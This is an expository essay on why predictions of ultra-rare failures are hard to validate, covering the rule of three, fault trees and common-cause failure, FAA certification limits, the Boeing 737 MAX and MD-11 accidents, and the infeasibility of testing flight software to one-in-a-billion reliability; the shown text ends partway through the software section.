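# Predicting very rare failures: why safety predictions are so hard to test

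## What it takes to test a prediction of a rare failure

The worst failures of airliners, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and train-control computers must almost never happen. Regulators often set numerical limits on how frequent such failures can be. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours for systems on civil aircraft, and one failure per trillion hours for a safety-critical processor on urban trains. These limits are failure rates, which give the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as a flight hour, a year of reactor operation or a mile of road. Engineers use the term "ultra-high reliability" for rates below about one failure per ten million hours.

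Nobody can observe a rate that low before a system enters service, and in many cases nobody ever will. Engineers calculate it instead, usually by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which many industries call quantitative risk assessment. Analysts list the events that would have to combine to cause an accident, estimate the chance of each, and combine the estimates. The practice dates from the 1960s, when engineers on the Minuteman missile and the Boeing 747 used an early form of it. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) say that PRA, done well, probably helps people design safer systems, but they searched for evidence that its numbers are accurate and found very little.

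People easily confuse the question of whether a particular aircraft or reactor is safe enough with the question of whether the method that produced its safety figure can be trusted to produce the next one. Answering the second question takes validation, which means checking the method's predictions against what happens, using evidence the method did not use. The two answers can differ, because a plant may be very safe even though the calculation behind its licence was nonsense, and a sound method may correctly predict that a plant is dangerous.

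### What a clean record shows about a system

Most of the evidence about a rare failure consists of its absence. Suppose that each use of a system carries the same unknown chance p of failure, and that n independent uses have gone by without one. The probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising the clean run becomes, so the analyst looks for the value of p at which it would have had only a 5% chance:

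(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of failure, which means that bounds calculated this way are too low in only 5% of cases.

The rule is best known in medicine, where James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised it in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. The surgeons had reported no injuries to a major blood vessel that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% per operation in the largest series to 12% in the smallest.

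For a machine that runs continuously, the same algebra gives an upper bound of 3/t failures per hour after t failure-free hours. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours would therefore take three billion failure-free hours. The NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli later used this arithmetic to draw hard conclusions about flight software.

The bound is a worst case, and it causes problems when analysts use it as an estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, point out that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. A high figure isn't always cautious either, because it can make a danger look smaller. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe how Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme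 that had until then produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no positives. The chance that she had the disorder came to 1.8% when the rule of three was used for the false-positive rate, and 5.3% when a best estimate was used instead.

Their best estimate came from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a probability distribution for the unknown quantity (the prior) and revises it in the light of the evidence (the posterior). For failure-free evidence the calculation is short. Let λ be the unknown failure rate, and let the prior treat all values of λ alike. After t₀ hours without a failure, the posterior density of λ is t₀ × e^(−λt₀). If the rate is λ, the system survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over the posterior gives

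P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another thousand, so an even chance of a billion requires first observing a billion hours without a failure. The same posterior gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, so with this prior the Bayesian bound matches the rule of three.

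"No prior knowledge" is hard to define, though. Littlewood and Strigini chose the flat prior partly because a more usual way of expressing ignorance doesn't work when there are no failures, and they concede that their prior is unrealistic. Winkler and colleagues show how much the choice of prior can affect the result. In their main example, 167 patients have received a new X-ray contrast agent and none has had a serious reaction. Several priors that statisticians regard as uninformative give 95% limits on the reaction rate ranging from almost zero to 1.8%. Using the flat prior, which gives the highest limit, means assuming beforehand that the agent is as likely as not to harm more than half of all patients. A prior centred on the old agent's known rate of 15 reactions in 10,000 lowers the limit to 0.11%.

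So real prior knowledge can help a great deal, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but is tested for only a thousand. One prior that would let an observer accept the system after a test without failures already gives it a 45.8% chance of lasting the million hours, and the test raises this to 50%.

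### What a clean record shows about a method

If a PRA predicts one accident in a million years, forty years without an accident is "negligible evidence" that it was correct, according to Rae and colleagues. Pooling data from many plants helps less than one might hope.

Suppose a method predicts one accident per million years at each of 100 plants, which then run for 40 years. Over those 4,000 plant-years, the expected number of accidents is 0.004 if the method is right and 0.04 if the true rate is ten times higher. If accidents are independent and occur at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e raised to minus the expected number, which is 99.6% at the predicted rate and 96.1% at the higher rate. Forty years without an accident therefore favours the predicted rate by a factor of only 99.6/96.1, or about 1.04. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would end up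 51% confident in the method's prediction.

| True accident rate per plant-year | Expected accidents in 4,000 plant-years | Chance of no accident | Factor by which no accident favours the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (as predicted) | 0.004 | 99.6% | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 96.1% | 1.04 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 67.0% | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | 54 |

The plants' operating record would probably reveal only an error of about a thousandfold. To reach a factor of 20 against the tenfold error, all hundred plants would have to run without an accident for about 3,300 years, or 333,000 plant-years.

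The same 4,000 plant-years are much more useful for judging whether the plants are safe enough than for testing the method that predicted their accident rate. By the rule of three, they put the average accident rate below about 1 in 1,300 per year, which would be enough if society accepted 1 in 1,000. Testing the method is harder because the evidence has to bear on the predicted rate, which may be far lower than society needs or the record can confirm. Pooling the plants also hides errors that cancel. A method that rated half the plants far too safe and the other half far too dangerous could match the total perfectly and still be useless for choosing between them.

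An accident would be more informative. One or more in the forty years would favour the tenfold error over an accurate prediction by a factor of nearly ten. But engineers would then modify the plants and revise the method, so the test would have to start again with new predictions.

Two weaker checks remain. The first is to compare predictions with outcomes for the more common events inside the calculation, such as pump failures. Rae and colleagues accept that such comparisons exist, but some of the outcomes are also inputs to the larger calculation, so they do not test its result independently. The second is to see whether the method is repeatable. If competent teams apply it to the same plant and get very different answers, most of them must be wrong. In several benchmark exercises, which were set up to make this comparison, the answers differed by orders of magnitude. Agreement would have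 proved much less, because all the teams could have made the same mistake.

### Judgement, statistics and trials

The physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions "trans-scientific" when they are beyond what science can answer. According to Uppuluri's *Rare Events*, a review from around 1980, one of Weinberg's examples was the probability of reactor catastrophes that have never occurred. Gathering statistics on them would require building many more reactors or waiting a very long time. Engineers who can do neither rely on engineering judgement, historical statistics and trials, usually in combination.

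Every assessment depends on judgement, beginning with the list of things that might go wrong, but nobody has tested the experts on the kind of question they are answering. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, while an engineer who expects a certain pipe to burst once in 100,000 years will not learn within a career whether that estimate was right. Decades of experience with pipes do not by themselves teach anyone to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000,000. Assessors also face pressure to produce particular numbers. Rae and colleagues' catalogue of flaws in risk assessments includes careless use of expert opinion and results that look contrived because they exactly meet a target set in advance.

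Predicting failures from historical statistics instead of opinion requires choosing a reference class, the set of past systems whose record is taken to apply to the new one. Littlewood and Strigini separate two possible errors: the sample may misrepresent the class, and the new system may not belong to the class at all. Even if the new system does belong, a perfect record supports only modest confidence. If a development method has produced n successful products out of n, and the analyst started out knowing nothing about its success rate, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one in twelve chance that the next product will not succeed. To show how hard it is to judge whether a system belongs to a class, they ask whether building an automatic landing system resembles building computer-operated flight controls, and answer that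 nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Narrowing the class makes the data more relevant but leaves less of it.

Trials avoid that problem because they test the actual system, but the setting may differ from real use. Predictions from testing hold only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use, and Littlewood and Strigini remark that the reliability of the same operating system varies greatly from site to site. Engineers can test a bridge or a wing with a load greater than any it will meet and infer that it will survive smaller ones. This works because strength varies smoothly with stress. Software fails on particular combinations of events that aren't obvious, and often there is no equivalent of load that testers can increase. Rare failures also tend to need rare conditions, which the test designer has to think of before they can be tested.

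None of the three is enough alone, and combining them may not help much. Littlewood and Strigini considered a product with both a good development record and a long test without failures. They concluded that this combination raises confidence, but not dramatically.

### Fault trees and common-cause failure

PRA can work around the shortage of accident data by breaking an accident down into events common enough to have left a record. Uppuluri lists this as one of four techniques that the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used for statistically rare events. The others were pooling data samples, dividing continuous events into discrete ones, and extrapolating from minor to catastrophic severities.

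NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes how to build a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of causes that lead to one accident. The analyst starts with the accident, or "top event", identifies its immediate causes, then the immediate causes of those, and continues down to events for which there are data. The analyst joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if all of them must occur. When the events are independent and their probabilities small, the analyst adds the probabilities at an OR gate, which is a close approximation, and multiplies them at an AND gate.

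An emergency cooling system might have one water tank and two pumps, either of which can do the job. No water arrives if the tank is empty OR if pump A AND pump B fail to start. If the tank is empty on one demand in a million, each pump fails on one in a thousand, and the pumps fail independently, then both pumps fail together on 0.001 × 0.001, or one demand in a million. The top event, no water arriving, therefore has a probability of about 2 in a million. This is the system's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it has to act. Several thousand pump starts are enough to estimate a pump's failure probability, without waiting for both pumps to fail at once.

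An event tree runs in the opposite direction, from one starting event to its possible outcomes. Suppose normal cooling fails once in ten years. Emergency cooling then has a 2 in a million chance of failing. If it fails, the operators try to connect a fire hose in time, and one time in ten they don't manage it. Multiplying along the worst branch gives 0.1 × 0.000002 × 0.1, or one accident in 50 million years. No operating record could test that number, even though the inputs are fairly ordinary.

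Multiplying the failure probabilities of the two pumps is the weak step, because it assumes that the pumps fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several such components. NASA gives real examples: check valves that were installed backwards, which nobody noticed because nobody tested them afterwards, and sets of valves that were left in the wrong position after maintenance. Common-cause terms account for shared causes that the analyst has not drawn into the tree, so they do not cover the shared water tank, which is already there.

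The simplest way to include common-cause failures is the beta-factor model, one of those in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures disables the whole group and that the rest are independent. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a shared fraction of about 1.07% from US reactor data in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. If β is 1% in our example, common causes disable both pumps with a probability of 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million demands, and independent failures add about one more. With the tank included, the probability of the top event rises from 2 to 12 in a million. Shared causes that account for only 1% of each pump's failures have therefore multiplied the system's failure probability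 by six. The accident at the end of the event tree goes from once in 50 million years to once in about 8 million.

Adding a third identical pump does little good. If failures were independent, it would cut the chance of losing all the pumps to one in a billion. In the beta-factor model, the chance stays at 10 in a million because the common cause disables the new pump too. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, states that, in general, redundancy cannot reduce the total failure probability below the common-cause probability. In more refined models, which include causes that disable only some of the pumps, the third pump helps somewhat more.

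The answer now depends mainly on β, which has to be estimated from records of common-cause events. Ma and colleagues count 164 such events at US reactors in the five years from 1997 to 2001 and only 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for reactor safety, but it leaves less data for each new estimate of β. Analysts must also decide which components might share a cause. According to the NRC handbook, there is no current guidance on how to weigh factors such as a difference in manufacturer, and the groupings in the agency's own models rest on the developers' "experience and expectation" and on what information the plant owners' assessments provide. The tree was supposed to make judgement and the choice of reference class less important, but the estimate of β still depends on both.

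### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A missing common cause is one way for an analysis to be mistaken, and there are many others. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, drew a general conclusion from this. An analyst who reports a probability of disaster is really reporting the probability given that the analysis is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the analysis being sound. Then

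P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion, but the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong the true chance is 1 in 10,000. The case in which the model is right adds almost exactly 1 in a billion to the total chance of disaster. The case in which it is wrong adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total is therefore about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure, and 99% of it comes from the case in which the model is wrong. If the analysts refined the model until it gave 1 in a trillion, but it was still as likely to be wrong, the total would hardly change. Reported figures can be much lower still. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records a spoken estimate of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron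 Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

Ord and colleagues offer some rough evidence on whether 1 in 1,000 is a fair guess at how often careful analyses are wrong. One statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. Neither example is much like a reactor study or a physics paper, and Ord and colleagues allow that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. Their historical cases are closer comparisons. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

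Their most telling case comes from the safety report for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York State. Physicists had put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter at under 2 in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. The argument did have a gap. It used the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves in a place that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was lower than the original, at under 1 in a trillion per year.

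In this episode, experts overlooked a serious flaw in an argument with the highest possible stakes, but the conclusion still held after the repair. The important quantity is therefore the chance of disaster when the analysis is wrong, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. Engineers sometimes avoid the problem by assuming the worst, that the system fails whenever an assumption does. In the example, this would raise the total from the reported 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000, a millionfold increase. Where the true probability lies between these figures depends on the chance of disaster when the analysis is wrong, which nobody has measured.

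One objection is that doubt about an analysis could lower the estimate as easily as raise it. That is true for a moderate probability, but when the reported figure is 1 in a billion, practically every alternative is higher. A second objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that when no mechanism for disaster is apparent, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel. This reply works for pencils but gives less guidance for a reactor or a new technology, where mechanisms are easy to imagine and hard to quantify.

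They suggest checking the model's predictions for smaller, more common accidents, having other people repeat the calculations, looking for separate arguments that lead to the same result, and having a team of critics challenge the assessors. A second analysis helps more when its errors are independent of the first's. If two analyses each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw and their errors are unrelated, both will be flawed only once in a million times. But analysts who trained in the same places and use the same failure data are, like the two pumps, not fully independent. If one flaw in a hundred is common to both analyses, the chance that both are flawed rises to about 1 in 90,000.

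## Aircraft systems: the one-in-a-billion requirement and the Boeing 737 MAX

### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours goes back to a rough calculation that British regulators made in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. The history is in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance for manufacturers.

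The British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that about 10% of them came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems, such as controls and hydraulics. They wanted Concorde to do no worse, so they limited severe accidents from all its systems combined to one per ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Checking an aircraft against that total meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic "failure conditions" and divided the total of 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, that various combinations of broken parts might produce. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and still uses the same numbers.

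The 10% was a rough estimate and the 100 was an assumption. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, their total probability could be three times what the regulators intended even if each one met its limit.

A thousand aircraft that each fly about nine hours a day for 30 years accumulate roughly 100 million flight hours. If a particular catastrophic failure has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, there is about a one in ten chance that it ever happens in the fleet. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that the failure is not anticipated to occur during the whole life of all aircraft of the type. But with 100 such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophic accidents in the fleet would be ten.

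Even if the whole fleet were retired without that failure ever occurring, the rule of three would only put its rate below thirty times the limit.

### What the FAA asks for

The allowed probability depends on how bad the failure would be:

| Severity | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
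| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The word "about" allows some leeway. For the last two classes, the FAA is willing to accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit, because the data rarely justify more precision.

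A low enough calculated probability is not sufficient on its own, though. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. The FAA also refuses to accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It describes the numbers as aids to engineering judgement and says they are not its goals or expectations for accident rates.

### How an assessment reaches its number

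A system safety assessment begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what each system does, work out how each function could be lost or go wrong, and give each resulting failure condition a severity class. The FAA calls this step "necessarily qualitative". Engineers rely on service experience and on engineering and operational judgement, and may also need simulator or flight tests when the effects are complicated. The severity class sets the limit that the later calculation has to meet.

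The engineers then estimate how likely each failure condition is. For a major condition in familiar equipment, a good service history is usually enough. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally need a detailed analysis, in which engineers work up from the failures of individual parts and use a fault tree to work down from the accident. Boeing's *737 789 elevator control system description safety analysis* (2022), for example, starts with a hazard assessment and then gives fault trees for the failures that Boeing's engineers rated hazardous or catastrophic.

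Suppose an aircraft has a main and a backup control for some surface, and losing both would be catastrophic. Records of similar parts give the main control a failure rate of one per million hours. The backup fails just as often, but it sits idle, so nobody notices a failure until the next inspection, and mechanics inspect it only every 1,000 hours. By the end of that interval, the chance that the backup has already failed is 1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 1,000, which is the most the FAA normally accepts for a hidden failure of this kind. Multiplying that chance by the main control's failure rate gives one double failure per billion hours, which just meets the requirement.

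The two failure rates come from component records, which the FAA warns are typically too imprecise for accurate estimates. The check interval is a maintenance choice. If the failure mattered only in certain weather, the engineers could take the probability of that weather from an FAA list. They don't assign software a failure probability, because nobody can test it thoroughly enough to measure one. The FAA relies on strict development methods instead.

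Engineers rely largely on judgement to decide whether failures are independent, and they support it by inspecting the design for possible common causes, such as shared power supplies and leaks. If common causes were behind just 1% of failures, the calculated probability would be too low, as with the two cooling pumps, and here it would be too low by a factor of more than ten. The FAA's rule is stricter than this calculation because it treats failures that engineers cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

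Engineers don't assign a probability to the crew's reaction either, because the FAA considers it infeasible at present to put numbers on crew errors. If specialists conclude that pilots will recognise the problem and can deal with it without excessive workload, the engineers may assume that the pilots succeed. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the design or the task.

This yes-or-no judgement can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. If test pilots found that a crew could cope fairly easily with losing both controls, the engineers might rate the condition as major. The limit would then be 1 in 100,000 per hour, which the main control would meet comfortably without any backup. That would relax the requirement by a factor of 10,000, far more than the engineers could gain by adjusting the failure rate of a part.

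### MCAS and the assumed pilot

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing's remedy included a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. A high reading from either of the two angle-of-attack sensors could trigger it. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

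Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), they rated this failure as major in normal flight. They assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabilizer's movement, counter it with the ordinary controls, re-trim at once and, if necessary, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which uses two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

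Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the control column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate any cause for the movement, such as a sensor falsely reading high. That fault would also set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that rattles the control column, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, none of which the test included. An international panel, quoted in Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), found that Boeing had also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would re-trim after each.

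On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia had the failure in flight. Their left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the stick shaker ran for the whole flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew landed safely. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew trimmed it back up each time, but not fully the last few times, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

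On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew had a similar failure just after take-off. The flight recorder indicates that they used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact the electric trim was apparently on again, and MCAS trimmed the nose down once more. The crash killed 157 people.

The NTSB found that the three crews had each responded differently and that none had responded as Boeing assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots. The FAA and industry had reported in a joint 2002 study that the methods for checking assumptions about human responses needed improvement. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop such methods and re-examine what its guidance allowed manufacturers to assume, because other aircraft might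 depend on similar assumptions.

The "major" rating affected the design as well as the probability limit. If Boeing had rated unintended MCAS movement as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited a design in which one faulty sensor could cause it, without any need to calculate probabilities.

In its 2024 guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and to consider what happens if they react late or not at all. Specialists may have to confirm their conclusions in a simulator. The FAA still doesn't ask for a probability that the crew will fail.

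### The estimate after the first crash

The FAA did use such a probability once the MAX was in service. After the Lion Air crash, it issued a directive telling crews how to respond to the fault. It then estimated, on 3 December 2018 according to FlightGlobal, that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected MCAS. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the rate as one every two or three years.

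The estimate depended most on two assumptions. According to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*, it covered 45 years and a fleet that would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 out of 100 crews to follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds.

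If every crew that failed to react crashed, 15 crashes at a 1% failure rate imply about 1,500 MCAS malfunctions over the life of the fleet. If half the crews failed to react, the same number of malfunctions would cause about 750 crashes. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the crew failure rate, for which the FAA had little evidence. The two Lion Air crews had flown before the directive was issued, so their flights gave no evidence of whether it worked. The Ethiopian crew was the first known to face the fault after the directive.

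Their crash came 97 days after the estimate. Fifteen crashes in 45 years is one every three years, or about 0.09 expected crashes in 97 days. The expected number under the FAA's assumptions was even lower, because the fleet had barely begun to grow. A crash that soon would be much more likely if far more than 1% of crews would have failed, though it doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

Peter DeFazio, who chaired the congressional committee investigating the MAX, told a hearing that the 99-in-100 assumption was "tragically wrong". He also said that the FAA's analysis "was correct". It correctly predicted more crashes, but if the assumption was wrong, the predicted number was probably too low. No one will find out by how much, because regulators grounded the aircraft after the second crash and Boeing changed the software.

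Even 15 crashes would have been an appalling record for a modern airliner, but the FAA let the MAX keep flying. The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, who took office after the analysis, defended the decision at the hearing. Aerospace America reports that the agency had believed the directive was sufficient while Boeing worked on the software.

Congress later ordered a review of the FAA's estimation method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) reports that FAA managers gave the reviewers a copy of the MAX estimate but declined to discuss it, so the reviewers could not assess it. They did find that the method lacked data for its conditional probabilities, the chances that one event in a sequence leads to the next. They suggested filling some of the gaps with the fault trees that manufacturers had already built for certification. They thought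 this could also reveal failure conditions that the original designers had missed.

### A known part failure on the MD-11

In November 2025 an engine and its pylon came off the wing of a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The case is about how Boeing, the airline and the FAA judged a part that they knew had failed before. The 10⁻⁹ limit for systems did not apply to that part, because engine mounts belong to the aircraft's structure, which has its own certification rules.

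The part was a steel bearing inside the engine mount. In 2011 Boeing had written to operators about failures of this bearing. *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing called for changes to how mechanics inspected it, but also described the existing inspection requirements as sufficient. UPS says Boeing told it that a failure would not endanger the aircraft. Boeing added an improved inspection procedure to the maintenance manual but never to the approved schedule that would have made it compulsory, and UPS did not adopt it. UPS and Boeing still disagree about what the guidance meant (Betz, 2026, *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections*).

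Boeing also persuaded the FAA to lengthen the interval between required inspections from 19,900 flights to 29,260. By then it had received seven reports of the bearing problem, all from aircraft that had not yet reached the old limit, and three more reports followed. The aircraft that crashed had made 21,043 flights, so under the original schedule mechanics should already have inspected the mount thoroughly.

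The earlier bearing failures were precursors, events that go part of the way to an accident. None of them had led to the loss of an engine, but seven harmless failures out of seven only give a 95% upper bound of 35% on the chance that the next one is disastrous, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Ten out of ten give 26%. (These figures come from the full formula, because the shortcut 3/n is too rough for so few trials.) The count alone could never have shown that the failures were safe. That required an engineering argument that the lugs attaching the engine to the wing would hold after the bearing broke. At hearings in May 2026, officials from Boeing and the FAA acknowledged that they had not realised that a failed bearing could lead to broken lugs. Aviation Week's *MD-11 Crash* (2026) reports that the material released by the NTSB also revealed flaws in a Boeing safety analysis.

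FedEx resumed flying its MD-11s that month, and it must now replace the bearings every 4,000 flights. UPS retired its MD-11s. In July 2026 Funk reported that the NTSB might not publish its final report on the cause until late 2026 or early 2027.

### How much the accident record supports

The MAX crashes led some critics to reject the whole system. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, argues that if an aircraft can comply with the regulations and still crash twice in five months, the regulations are fundamentally flawed. The FAA, by contrast, says it has kept the Concorde numbers because service experience shows that the resulting level of safety is still acceptable.

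A long service record can be serious evidence that an airliner is safe enough. For example, a hundred million flight hours without a catastrophic system failure would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that an aircraft type met the British target for all such failures combined.

The same record would barely test the individual calculations, since a failure whose true rate was ten times the predicted 10⁻⁹ would still have a 37% chance of never appearing. The aircraft might also be safe for reasons other than the calculations. The rule against single failures requires designers to provide a second line of defence whatever their fault trees show. The FAA credits the record to fail-safe design and to a combination of qualitative and quantitative guidance, and no one can tell from the record how much each contributed.

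The safety record also covers flights made after faults were corrected. Boeing rewrote MCAS after the MAX crashes, and operators now replace MD-11 bearings that they used to leave in place. Fixes like these, made after an accident or near miss, improve the later figures and make the original predictions look more accurate than they were. A test of the predictions would have to count what happened to each aircraft type before anyone corrected it.

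The MAX would do badly in such a test because Boeing misjudged what pilots would do, not because it got a 10⁻⁹ estimate wrong. Boeing had rated unintended MCAS movement as "major", so it never had to show that this was a one-in-a-billion event. The sensors may have been as reliable as that rating required, and the crashes don't show otherwise. The good record of earlier Boeing models may have helped to hide the misjudgement. Their crews had presumably coped with simpler trim failures, which were a poor guide to how pilots would handle a fault that kept coming back amid several other alarms.

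The judgement that crews would react correctly could have been tested, unlike a rate of 10⁻⁹. To support a claim that 99 crews in 100 would react correctly, Boeing would have needed about 300 crews in a row to succeed in the simulator. A much smaller test could have revealed a gross error. If half of all crews would fail, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 1 in 1,000. Pilots in a simulator expect trouble, so ten successes would have been weaker evidence than this figure suggests. But if several of ten crews had failed when the simulator reproduced the sensor fault and all its alarms, Boeing could hardly have kept the "major" rating.

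## Flight and reactor software: how far testing can go

Aircraft engineers calculate failure rates for sensors and pumps but assign none to software, which does not wear out. A program that mishandles some combination of inputs does so every time that combination occurs. But nobody knows beforehand which combinations those are or when they will occur, so it is reasonable to speak of software as having a failure rate. If a program has the same small chance p of mishandling each input and receives K inputs per hour, it fails about K × p times per hour.

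Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs per second, while software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency hardly ever has to act. This difference greatly affects how much testers can show about the software's reliability.

### Waiting for a failure

In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that may have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average it would run for ten billion hours between failures. They worked out how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see it fail once:

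| Identical units on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testing more units shortens the wait, but Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten. A single failure would also be weak evidence of the software's failure rate. Software that exactly met the requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing in the first tenth of the expected time, and it would then look at least ten times worse than it was. Showing with 95% confidence that the software met the requirement would take 30 billion failure-free hours, by the rule of three.

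### Extrapolating from the bugs already found

When a program fails a test, testers normally find the bug, fix it and carry on, and failures become rarer. A reliability growth model is a formula for this trend. Analysts use it to estimate the failure rate after the latest fix without restarting the test.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to predict how many fixes a program would need to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per flight. One program, A1, failed on 98% of inputs after one fix, on 0.26% after three and on 0.077% after six. They fitted a curve in which every fix divides the failure probability by the same factor, and estimated that factor at about four. A ten-hour flight at ten inputs per second involves 360,000 inputs, so the target is about 2.8 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. According to the curve, A1 would reach that level after 23 fixes.

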